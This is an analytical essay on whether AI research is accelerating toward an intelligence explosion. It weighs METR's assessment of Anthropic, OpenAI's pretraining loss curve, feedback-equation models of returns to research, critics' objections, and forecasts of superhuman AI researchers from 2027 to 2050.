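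The three measures that sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they support one another less than they seem to. In both fields a computer can often check an answer automatically, for example by running tests on a program, so a model can practise on millions of problems without a person marking its work. This is why reinforcement learning has worked so well there. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

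METR included work of this kind in its November update. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

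Similarly, METR found in earlier work that AI agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. Code may pass every test, for example, and still be too untidy to use.

These results measure the level of ability, but acceleration depends on how fast that level changes. A model that designs no useful evaluations scores zero, and so does a much better model that just misses the standard. METR will have to repeat its tests of judgement on several generations of models before anyone can tell whether this ability is growing more slowly, or at the same pace from a lower start.

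Even if AI improves only at work that can be checked, it could change a great deal, since that work includes much of software and mathematics. An intelligence explosion would require more, because AI research also involves choosing which experiments are worth running. If models keep getting better at writing the code for experiments but not at choosing them, people will still have to choose, and their speed will limit how fast the research can go.

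### One speed-up for each company

The industry's best score can start rising faster even if no company speeds up. Suppose one company gains 10 points a year on an index, while another gains 20 but starts 15 points behind. The best score rises by 10 points a year for eighteen months, until the faster company takes the lead, and by 20 points a year after that.

Revenue can accelerate for a similar reason. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This is acceleration in the strong sense, but OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic made up more of it. If both companies keep growing at these rates, combined growth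 can approach tenfold a year but never exceed it.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same reasoning to the ECI in late 2026. The slope of the best scores roughly doubled in 2024 because of OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's speedup to AI coding agents helping its researchers, an explanation nobody had given for OpenAI's because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Since each company had sped up only once, and by about the same factor, nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic had simply started getting large gains from training reasoning models a year after OpenAI did.

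This simple explanation rests on a few noisy scores, and two breaks of similar size can have different causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes much more of the acceleration to AI's help, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Even the shape of Anthropic's break is uncertain. METR rejected a jump alone in favour of a doubled slope, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the scores quite well. A forecaster who prefers the jump to the doubled slope will expect noticeably less progress in 2027.

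The Mythos models may also have brought forward progress that would have come anyway. Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company can't make its models five times larger every few months. On Anthropic's own index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months, but when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale and compared it with other companies' models, it was roughly on trend. Todd thought the jump was more likely to be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run than the start of an explosion, but didn't rule out an explosion.

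### The break in OpenAI's losses

The strongest evidence of a new speed-up in 2026 comes from pretraining. On 22 November, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's thirteen models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the losses two days later.

Their analysis fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. According to Techkoll, METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how an analyst draws the trend.

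The line before the break describes the early record poorly, because the loss dropped sharply and then levelled off. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The line takes three and a half years to fall by the same 0.08. After GPT-4, the loss hardly changed until the end of 2025, except in the larger GPT-4.5, and this long plateau makes any later improvement look dramatic.

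The speed-up is smaller when measured over a longer period. In 2026 a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, the loss fell by an average of 0.05 or 0.06 a year. Since February it has fallen about three times as fast, although the average includes those fast months. The recent fall is real progress on either comparison, but the "seven times faster" figure compares it with a period when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

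### Three explanations of the break

One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up research on pretraining. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex has contributed to insights about pretraining. It also reports that OpenAI's agents independently completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. If AI's help caused the break, better agents should produce better models, and the loss should fall faster and faster.

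The timing fits this explanation poorly. A company has to settle a model's design and then spend months training it before release. The research behind a model released in February or March 2026 therefore took place largely in 2025, when agents were even weaker than those that completed 23% of these tasks. AI's help is a more plausible cause of the improvements that came later in 2026 than of the break.

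gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues instead that OpenAI released two years of delayed improvements together. It had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the problems were solved, OpenAI could apply everything its researchers had learned in the meantime and train on computing power that had been growing all along. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for another run.

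On this account, the steep fall is a one-time step, and the loss should go back to falling more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. The explanation needs no new cause and accounts for both the plateau and the drop. But it depends on public remarks and on guesses about which models share the same pretraining. Gw argues that other explanations should have to beat this one, without claiming that it is definitely true, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

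The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code was small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for its switch to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Suppose a piece of code takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one. A model that predicts the code equally well has the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its average loss per token rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. This would make GPT-4o look worse than it was, and real progress after GPT-4 would look like a plateau. The change could exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it couldn't produce the steep fall since February unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. The small sample is also a limited problem,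 because every model was tested on the same code and an unusually hard passage would have raised all their losses.

Ord also objected that OpenAI tested its models on code, which recent models train on more heavily. They might therefore have improved more at predicting code than at predicting other text. Ivanov found that losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text moved closely together in models whose weights anyone can download, and concluded that the choice of test text matters little. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the makers of those models did.

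### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. They suggest this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different text, so nobody can compare the two slopes directly, but each curve can still show whether that company's pace changed.

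This counts against a pure artefact, since an error in OpenAI's sample or tokenizer wouldn't have affected Anthropic. It fits gw's explanation well, because OpenAI, whose pretraining had stalled, shows a sharp break, while Anthropic, which had kept improving, shows a mild one. AI-assisted research should have helped both companies, so it may have caused the smaller speed-up they seem to share. If it were the main cause of OpenAI's break, we would expect Anthropic's curve to bend about as sharply.

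### Why the indices didn't bend

If models improved so much at predicting text, their test scores should have risen faster too. But neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026. In a short note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation: models also differ in how well they use output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can score higher on tests even if its pretraining loss hardly changes.

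Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and its reasoning model o3 (2025) had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The 22-point gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

The METR researchers think the balance between pretraining and the use of output tokens has shifted at OpenAI. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, with 2 points from lower loss and 13 from better reasoning. If lower loss later adds 14 points a year and better reasoning only 1, the loss curve bends sharply while the index keeps rising at the same rate.

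Such an exact exchange would be a coincidence, though less surprising if the company moved chips and researchers from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. The indices might also include too few models from 2026 to show a modest break in the trend. The note offers a hypothesis, and METR reviewed it less thoroughly than its full reports. Still, it explains how the loss could fall much faster without overall progress speeding up. Anyone who treats the loss curve as the start of an explosion has to explain why the indices stayed on their earlier trend.

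### What to look for in 2027

Results over the next year should distinguish between some of these possibilities. The table gives rough forecasts for 2027, assuming each measure keeps the same tests. In the column for a step, the loss returns to its average pace since GPT-3.5, and the other two measures return to their pace before reasoning models.

| Change during 2027 | Step | New slope | Rising growth rate |
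|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls by 0.06 or less | Falls by about 0.16 | Falls by more than 0.16, and faster in the second half of the year |
| Longest time horizon | Grows about 3.3-fold | Grows about tenfold | Grows more than tenfold, with each doubling shorter than the last |
| Best score on the ECI | Rises by about 8 points | Rises by about 15 points | Rises by more than 15 points, and faster in the second half of the year |

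The earliest answer should come from loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A company starting at 0.76 would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the pace since February, a little over a year at the average pace since GPT-3.5, or about three years at the pace of 0.022 a year fitted to the period before February 2026. But if loss falls on schedule and the indices don't change, that would only repeat the puzzle of 2026.

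Time horizons could quickly reveal a sharp acceleration. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, horizons would grow 64-fold in just under a year. If each doubling took only 5% less time than the last, they would grow about twelvefold in a year, compared with tenfold at a constant doubling time, and METR's estimates are too uncertain to distinguish the two. Growth near tenfold would therefore rule out an imminent explosion but not the slow start of one.

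Todd recommends checking whether the next one or two major releases also beat the trend, because a single unusually large training run can't explain a series of above-trend releases. A second break in the trend at a company that had already switched to reasoning models would count strongly against nostalgebraist's explanation. So would faster progress on METR's tests of judgement, where reinforcement learning has helped least.

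Even if progress continues in a straight line at the new pace, AI's contribution inside the companies may still be growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Unless computing power grows faster to compensate, a company that sped up because of AI's help needs that help to keep increasing just to hold the new pace.

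## Will AI's part in AI research keep progress accelerating?

Good's intelligence explosion requires that, with each generation of AI, the extra research labour AI provides outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. A short equation gives the exact condition, and most of the 2026 arguments about an explosion are about the size of one number in it.

### The feedback equation

Let A be the level of a technology, such as how much useful work AI software can do on a fixed set of chips. Suppose that it improves like this:

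dA/dt = c × A^(1+s)

Here dA/dt is the gain per unit of time, c sets the initial speed, and s is the gain from more capable researchers minus the rising difficulty of new ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = c × A^s

If s is positive, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. If s is zero, the growth rate is constant and the curve is an ordinary exponential. If s is negative, the technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls. Von Foerster's population equation is the same equation with s very close to 1.

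Ord, the philosopher who suspected an artefact in OpenAI's loss curve, shows where s comes from in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He starts from a standard economic model of research with two effects. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Doubling A divides the growth that the same researchers can produce by 2^β, because they have already found the easier ideas. Once AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β, so:

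s = λ − β

If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, twice as many researchers work 1.62 times as fast on problems that are 1.41 times as hard, and the growth rate rises by 15%. If β is 0.9 instead, the problems become 1.87 times as hard and the growth rate falls by 13%.

### Ten doublings

Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^s, so the next doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

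| Time taken (months) | s = 0.2 | s = 0 | s = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 | 12 | 41.8 |
| All ten | 70 | 120 | 242 |

Ten doublings make the technology about a thousand times better. That takes less than six years in the first column and more than twenty in the last. But the first two doublings together take 22.4, 24 and 25.8 months across the columns, and these differences are far too small to detect with present measures of AI. Forecasters will need data from several doublings to estimate s from the curve.

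The size of s also depends on the scale. Measuring the square of A instead of A halves s but keeps its sign, so this change can't turn an accelerating technology into a slowing one.

With s at 0.2, all the doublings after the tenth would fit into another 23 months, and A would then be infinite. Ord argues that this is the least realistic part of the model. Researchers have to design a new AI system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one, and he calls the time this takes the generation time. A can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If a generation always takes at least three months, A never becomes infinite, though it may still grow faster than exponentially because each generation can bring a larger improvement than the last. Ord expects a period of super-exponential growth to end when companies can't shorten the generation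 time any further.

He also shows that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity in a finite time. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A rather than with a power of A, the result is the double exponential that Kurzweil often describes. The standard equation doesn't allow this, so economists who use it may treat all accelerating growth as more explosive than it is.

Ord thinks the model may also understate what could happen. The variable A measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of equally clever AI researchers, which Ord calls a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer.

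### What are the returns to research?

Economists usually report the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research. If the ratio is 1.4, each doubling of research effort eventually brings 1.4 doublings of the technology. A ratio above 1 means s is positive, so an automated research loop would speed up.

For software, some published estimates are below 1 and others are above it. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, puts the ratio at about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.1 for software that solves linear programming problems, a common type of optimisation. One of its 90% ranges runs from 0.82 to 2.42. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

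The last range is so wide that it rules out few possible futures. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take less than four years at a ratio of 3.6 and about 590 years at a ratio of 0.4.

More data of the same kind would be of limited help. Few organisations have recorded how much effort went into a piece of software, and the effort that matters is hard to define because one good researcher can be worth many average ones. Researchers also had more computing power every year, so there are almost no past examples of the situation the equation describes, in which research labour grows quickly while computing power stays fixed. The estimates lean slightly towards an explosion, but they don't justify confidence about the sign of s without other evidence.

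### Thorstad's objections and the reply

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence, and doubts only the growth that is supposed to follow. Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author replied to him and other critics in *Rebooting the singularity*.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. He argues that such a claim starts out improbable, so its supporters need many strong reasons for it, and showing that it is physically possible isn't enough.

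Davidson and his co-author respond by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version requires much less than the growth Thorstad attacks, and they argue that it is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. This is a good answer for a government deciding whether to prepare, but less so for someone who wants to know whether Good was right, because a few years of very fast progress could end without an explosion.

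Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He adds that replacing human researchers with machines won't help, because the machines would face the same shortage of easy ideas.

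He is right about that, and the defenders include the same effect in their models as β. The dispute is over whether β is larger than λ, and one of Thorstad's examples suggests that it need not be. He cites the eighteenfold increase in effort that Bloom and his co-authors found behind Moore's law. That is just over four doublings of effort, and transistor density doubled more than eighteen times in the same period. The returns were therefore above 4, even though each further percentage gain took more and more effort. Drug research seems to have much lower returns. So the fishing argument shows that s is smaller than λ, but we need the evidence on software to tell whether s is above zero.

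Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad doubts that necessary steps such as building factories and generating electricity could all become thousands of times more efficient. But a tenfold speed-up would still produce the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse predict. Bottlenecks of that size would rule out the strong version of the hypothesis but not the weak one.

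He also points to physical limits, such as the energy chips need and the size of atoms. A loop that improves only software can run for a while on existing chips, so these limits mostly affect how far it can go.

The last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the things that produce it. Thorstad cites evidence from chess and weather forecasting, as well as the number of transistors in the best circuits, which grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks few people would accept.

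Defenders of an explosion don't have to accept it either. The equation requires that more computing or better software produce more research, whatever happens to intelligence. Davidson and his co-author assume that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. A critic objected that running two AI systems in parallel isn't like hiring two researchers, because the systems are identical while each person brings new ideas. The co-author replied that if a company could make any number of copies of an imaginary engineer called Ava, they could all work on different problems, whereas a company that hires more people has to take weaker and weaker candidates. The critic accepted this for a few copies, but expected a whole company of Avas to share her blind spots.

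Both have a point, which again concerns the size of an effect. A company of identical researchers has a lower λ than a company of varied ones, but progress keeps accelerating as long as λ stays above β.

Thorstad's most useful criticism may be that Chalmers's Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. Any measurement of returns in 2026 likewise describes a single moment. Even if s is positive today, it could turn negative after three doublings, and the explosion would stop there.

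### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, but questions whether this feedback loop would run away even if it were fully autonomous. Based on the best data he had in September 2026, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy, a loop sustains itself when each improvement leads to another of the same size. If the loop were five to ten times too weak, each improvement would lead to another only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large. AI's help would then add a total of 11% to 25% to the original improvement before the effect died out. This is far more pessimistic than the estimates of λ/β for software, although the two may not measure quite the same thing.

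Naam supports the figure by observing that real research is harder than the tasks in benchmarks, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that the industry needs exponentially more resources to keep up its pace. He also argues that companies may need better AI merely to maintain the present rate of progress. This last argument is the most important because it explains how AI could do more and more of the research without any visible acceleration, since its help would only make up for the growing difficulty of the work.

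The best answer to him has two parts. The first is that the loop he measured was incomplete. While people still do much of the research, better AI speeds up only the part that AI does. If AI does half of a job and becomes ten times faster at it, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. If it does nine-tenths, the same improvement makes the job go 5.3 times as fast. Data from a period when people did most of the work may therefore be a poor guide to a loop without them.

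Outsiders could also see only released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for Good's loop.) Naam had asked for better data, and six weeks after his essay METR published some.

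The two parts show that Naam's evidence gave little support to his conclusion that the loop is weak. They don't show that the loop sustains itself, so his conclusion could still be true.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

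The main measurement tracks Anthropic's progress on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only statistical noise under one method. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. After weighing everything it saw, METR settled on roughly twice the earlier rate and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked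 on the assessment.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also thinks AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though some researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

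Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

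Some of the remaining evidence counts against a simple explanation. dprkay noticed that two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in the study mentioned hiring, and that one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic had redacted it. nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic was getting the gains from reasoning models a year after OpenAI did, an explanation that does not depend on AI agents.

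Evidence beyond that one index also supports the estimate. In a public document in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

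The finding also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This makes it less likely that the finding just reflects what people around METR expected.

A doubled pace still doesn't show whether s is positive or negative. When AI takes over work from people, the amount of research labour jumps, so progress speeds up even if s is negative, though in that case it would slow down again as ideas got harder to find. METR's study is good evidence that AI has begun to contribute a great deal, but only indirect evidence about what happens after it has taken over. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted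 parts of the study.

### Are the researchers ten times faster?

Cotra thinks a doubled pace is much more dramatic than it sounds, and she infers that AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers roughly tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version.

Cotra starts from the fact that AI capability depends on both training compute and software. If training compute grew no faster than before, the whole acceleration has to come from software. If the two used to contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about METR's figures.

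Better software in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. She assumes that they matter equally, so that:

software progress = √(labour × research computing)

If research computing stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Keeping up that pace for several months takes still more, because ideas get harder to find, and she estimates that labour would have to grow about tenfold.

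With a tenfold speed-up in this sense, it is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside the company. This is worth more than having ten times as many employees, because they would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match.

The match is weaker support than it looks, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers take about 20% longer over their tasks, though the developers believed the tools had made them faster. The models were much weaker then. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a follow-up became unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for a study. Their reluctance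 suggests that the tools had become useful, but it also removed the best way to measure how much they helped.

A calculation based on code output gives a lower figure. Anthropic's code output has grown about eightfold. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives a speed-up of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. AI does help with other things, so the true number is probably higher, but it could still be well below twelve.

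Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attacks the assumption that research computing stayed on its old trend. If AI lets researchers produce several times as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy them several times as much computing power to test those ideas. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's that is close to Cotra's:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

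If labour and computing grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and computing for 45%. Dividing the 80% that METR attributes to AI in these proportions gives 44% to AI's labour and 36% to research computing, with the other 20% due to something else. So in Tadepalli's account, neither AI's labour nor research computing explains as much as half.

Cotra's result depends heavily on how fast research computing grows. Suppose software has to progress 2.5 times as fast. Under her formula, this takes 6.25 times as much labour if research computing stays on its old trend, but only 2.5 times as much if research computing also grows by an extra factor of 2.5, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

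METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, since a company can spend more on experiments without growing its main training runs any faster. Some of the interviews support Tadepalli. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one Anthropic researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". But Tadepalli has no figures for the growth in research computing and infers it from the company's incentives. He also assumes that Anthropic could buy more computing at a constant price, which he admits is probably false. If each extra chip costs more than the last, the company buys fewer and AI's share rises, although he estimates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling to bring that share back to 80%.

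METR and Tadepalli also mean different things by AI's share of the acceleration. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused that part of the acceleration too, and METR's 80% could be right as a causal claim. Tadepalli's division is more useful for forecasting, because AI systems can multiply their own labour by improving software, but someone has to pay for the computing power that tests their ideas and take it away from other uses.

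In the earlier example of the feedback equation, λ was 0.7, β was 0.5 and s was 0.2. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed and labour has an exponent of only 0.55, the effective λ falls to about 0.39 and s to about −0.1. Progress then slows down instead of exploding, even though the returns to research are the same. More efficient software would let some experiments run on less computing power and offset part of this reduction, but nobody has measured how much.

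### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the well-known scenario AI 2027, reached a similar view within days of METR's study. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate, five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a pace in November below 4%.

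All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

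Their methods agree fairly well. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about research gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's own figures on automation gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their speed-up gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. But these estimates aren't independent. Most of them rely on data from one company, and METR's study was the largest single reason for the change. If Tadepalli is right about research computing, or nostalgebraist about the late arrival of reasoning models, several of the dates move later together.

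The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts), got very different answers. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050.

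| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| Experts | The same | 2050 (median) |

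The gap is partly due to differences between the questions. An AI could replace the researchers at Anthropic years before it outperformed nearly every judge, editor and head teacher, and because the panel's question covers every occupation, a single one that is hard to automate can delay the panel's date. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's study and OpenAI's loss curve. But the wording can't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project's second milestone is harder to meet than the panel's in most occupations, since it sets the standard at top experts, yet the forecasters still give it about an even chance of being met some twenty years sooner.

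The larger disagreement is about what happens after AI research is automated. Suppose that superhuman AI researchers arrive in mid-2027, that the panel's milestone needs software a thousand times more efficient, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The milestone then comes in the spring of 2033 if s is 0.2, and in the late summer of 2047 if s is −0.2.

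## What could make progress level off, and at what height?

Neither of those paths can continue forever, but we can't infer the height of the ceiling from the doubters' rule that every exponential becomes a sigmoid. Whether the Singularity happens depends on how that ceiling compares with the level of ability that would change the world, such as doing most human work as well as people do.

If AI progress follows a logistic curve with a ceiling at half that level, AI never reaches the level and remains a set of useful tools. If the ceiling is twice that level, AI reaches the level at the inflection point, when its percentage growth rate has already fallen to half the original rate. If the ceiling is a hundred times that level, the growth rate has fallen by only 1% when AI reaches the level, and people living through it would see no sign of a sigmoid.

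One proposed ceiling lies close to human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, calls it the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from what people have written, so they may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. This year's mathematical proofs don't settle the question, since a new proof can rely entirely on existing concepts, but they show how much models could do even if the barrier exists.

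The barrier would also apply to each AI system separately, but the number of systems could keep growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. After ten years at that pace, a company could run ten billion copies of today's AI, more than the number of people alive, for every copy it runs now.

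### Limits on inputs and limits on results

A chip shortage affects the curve differently from diminishing returns, because it limits how fast an input can grow, while diminishing returns limit how much ability a company gets from the inputs it has.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in effective computing by multiplying three factors, 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective computing by 4.5 a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from about three and a half months to five and a half. On their more cautious figure of fourfold a year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers test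 new ones on growing amounts of computing power, but effective computing would keep growing.

Nobody knows how to convert effective computing into ability. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of points to a capability index, a freeze in spending would cut progress to about 60% of its former pace. If returns vanish at some level, more computing won't raise ability beyond it. Smith describes a recent analysis in which the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. That is evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show where they would halt progress.

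### Money

If companies spend $500 billion on AI computing in 2026, which is roughly the right scale, and spending keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they will spend $3.1 trillion in 2028. That is about a tenth of American output, which DSHR's Blog's *Portents Of Doom* (2026) puts at nearly $32 trillion. By 2031 they would be spending $49 trillion a year, far more than the whole American economy produces. Growth in spending therefore has to slow within about five years, and probably sooner.

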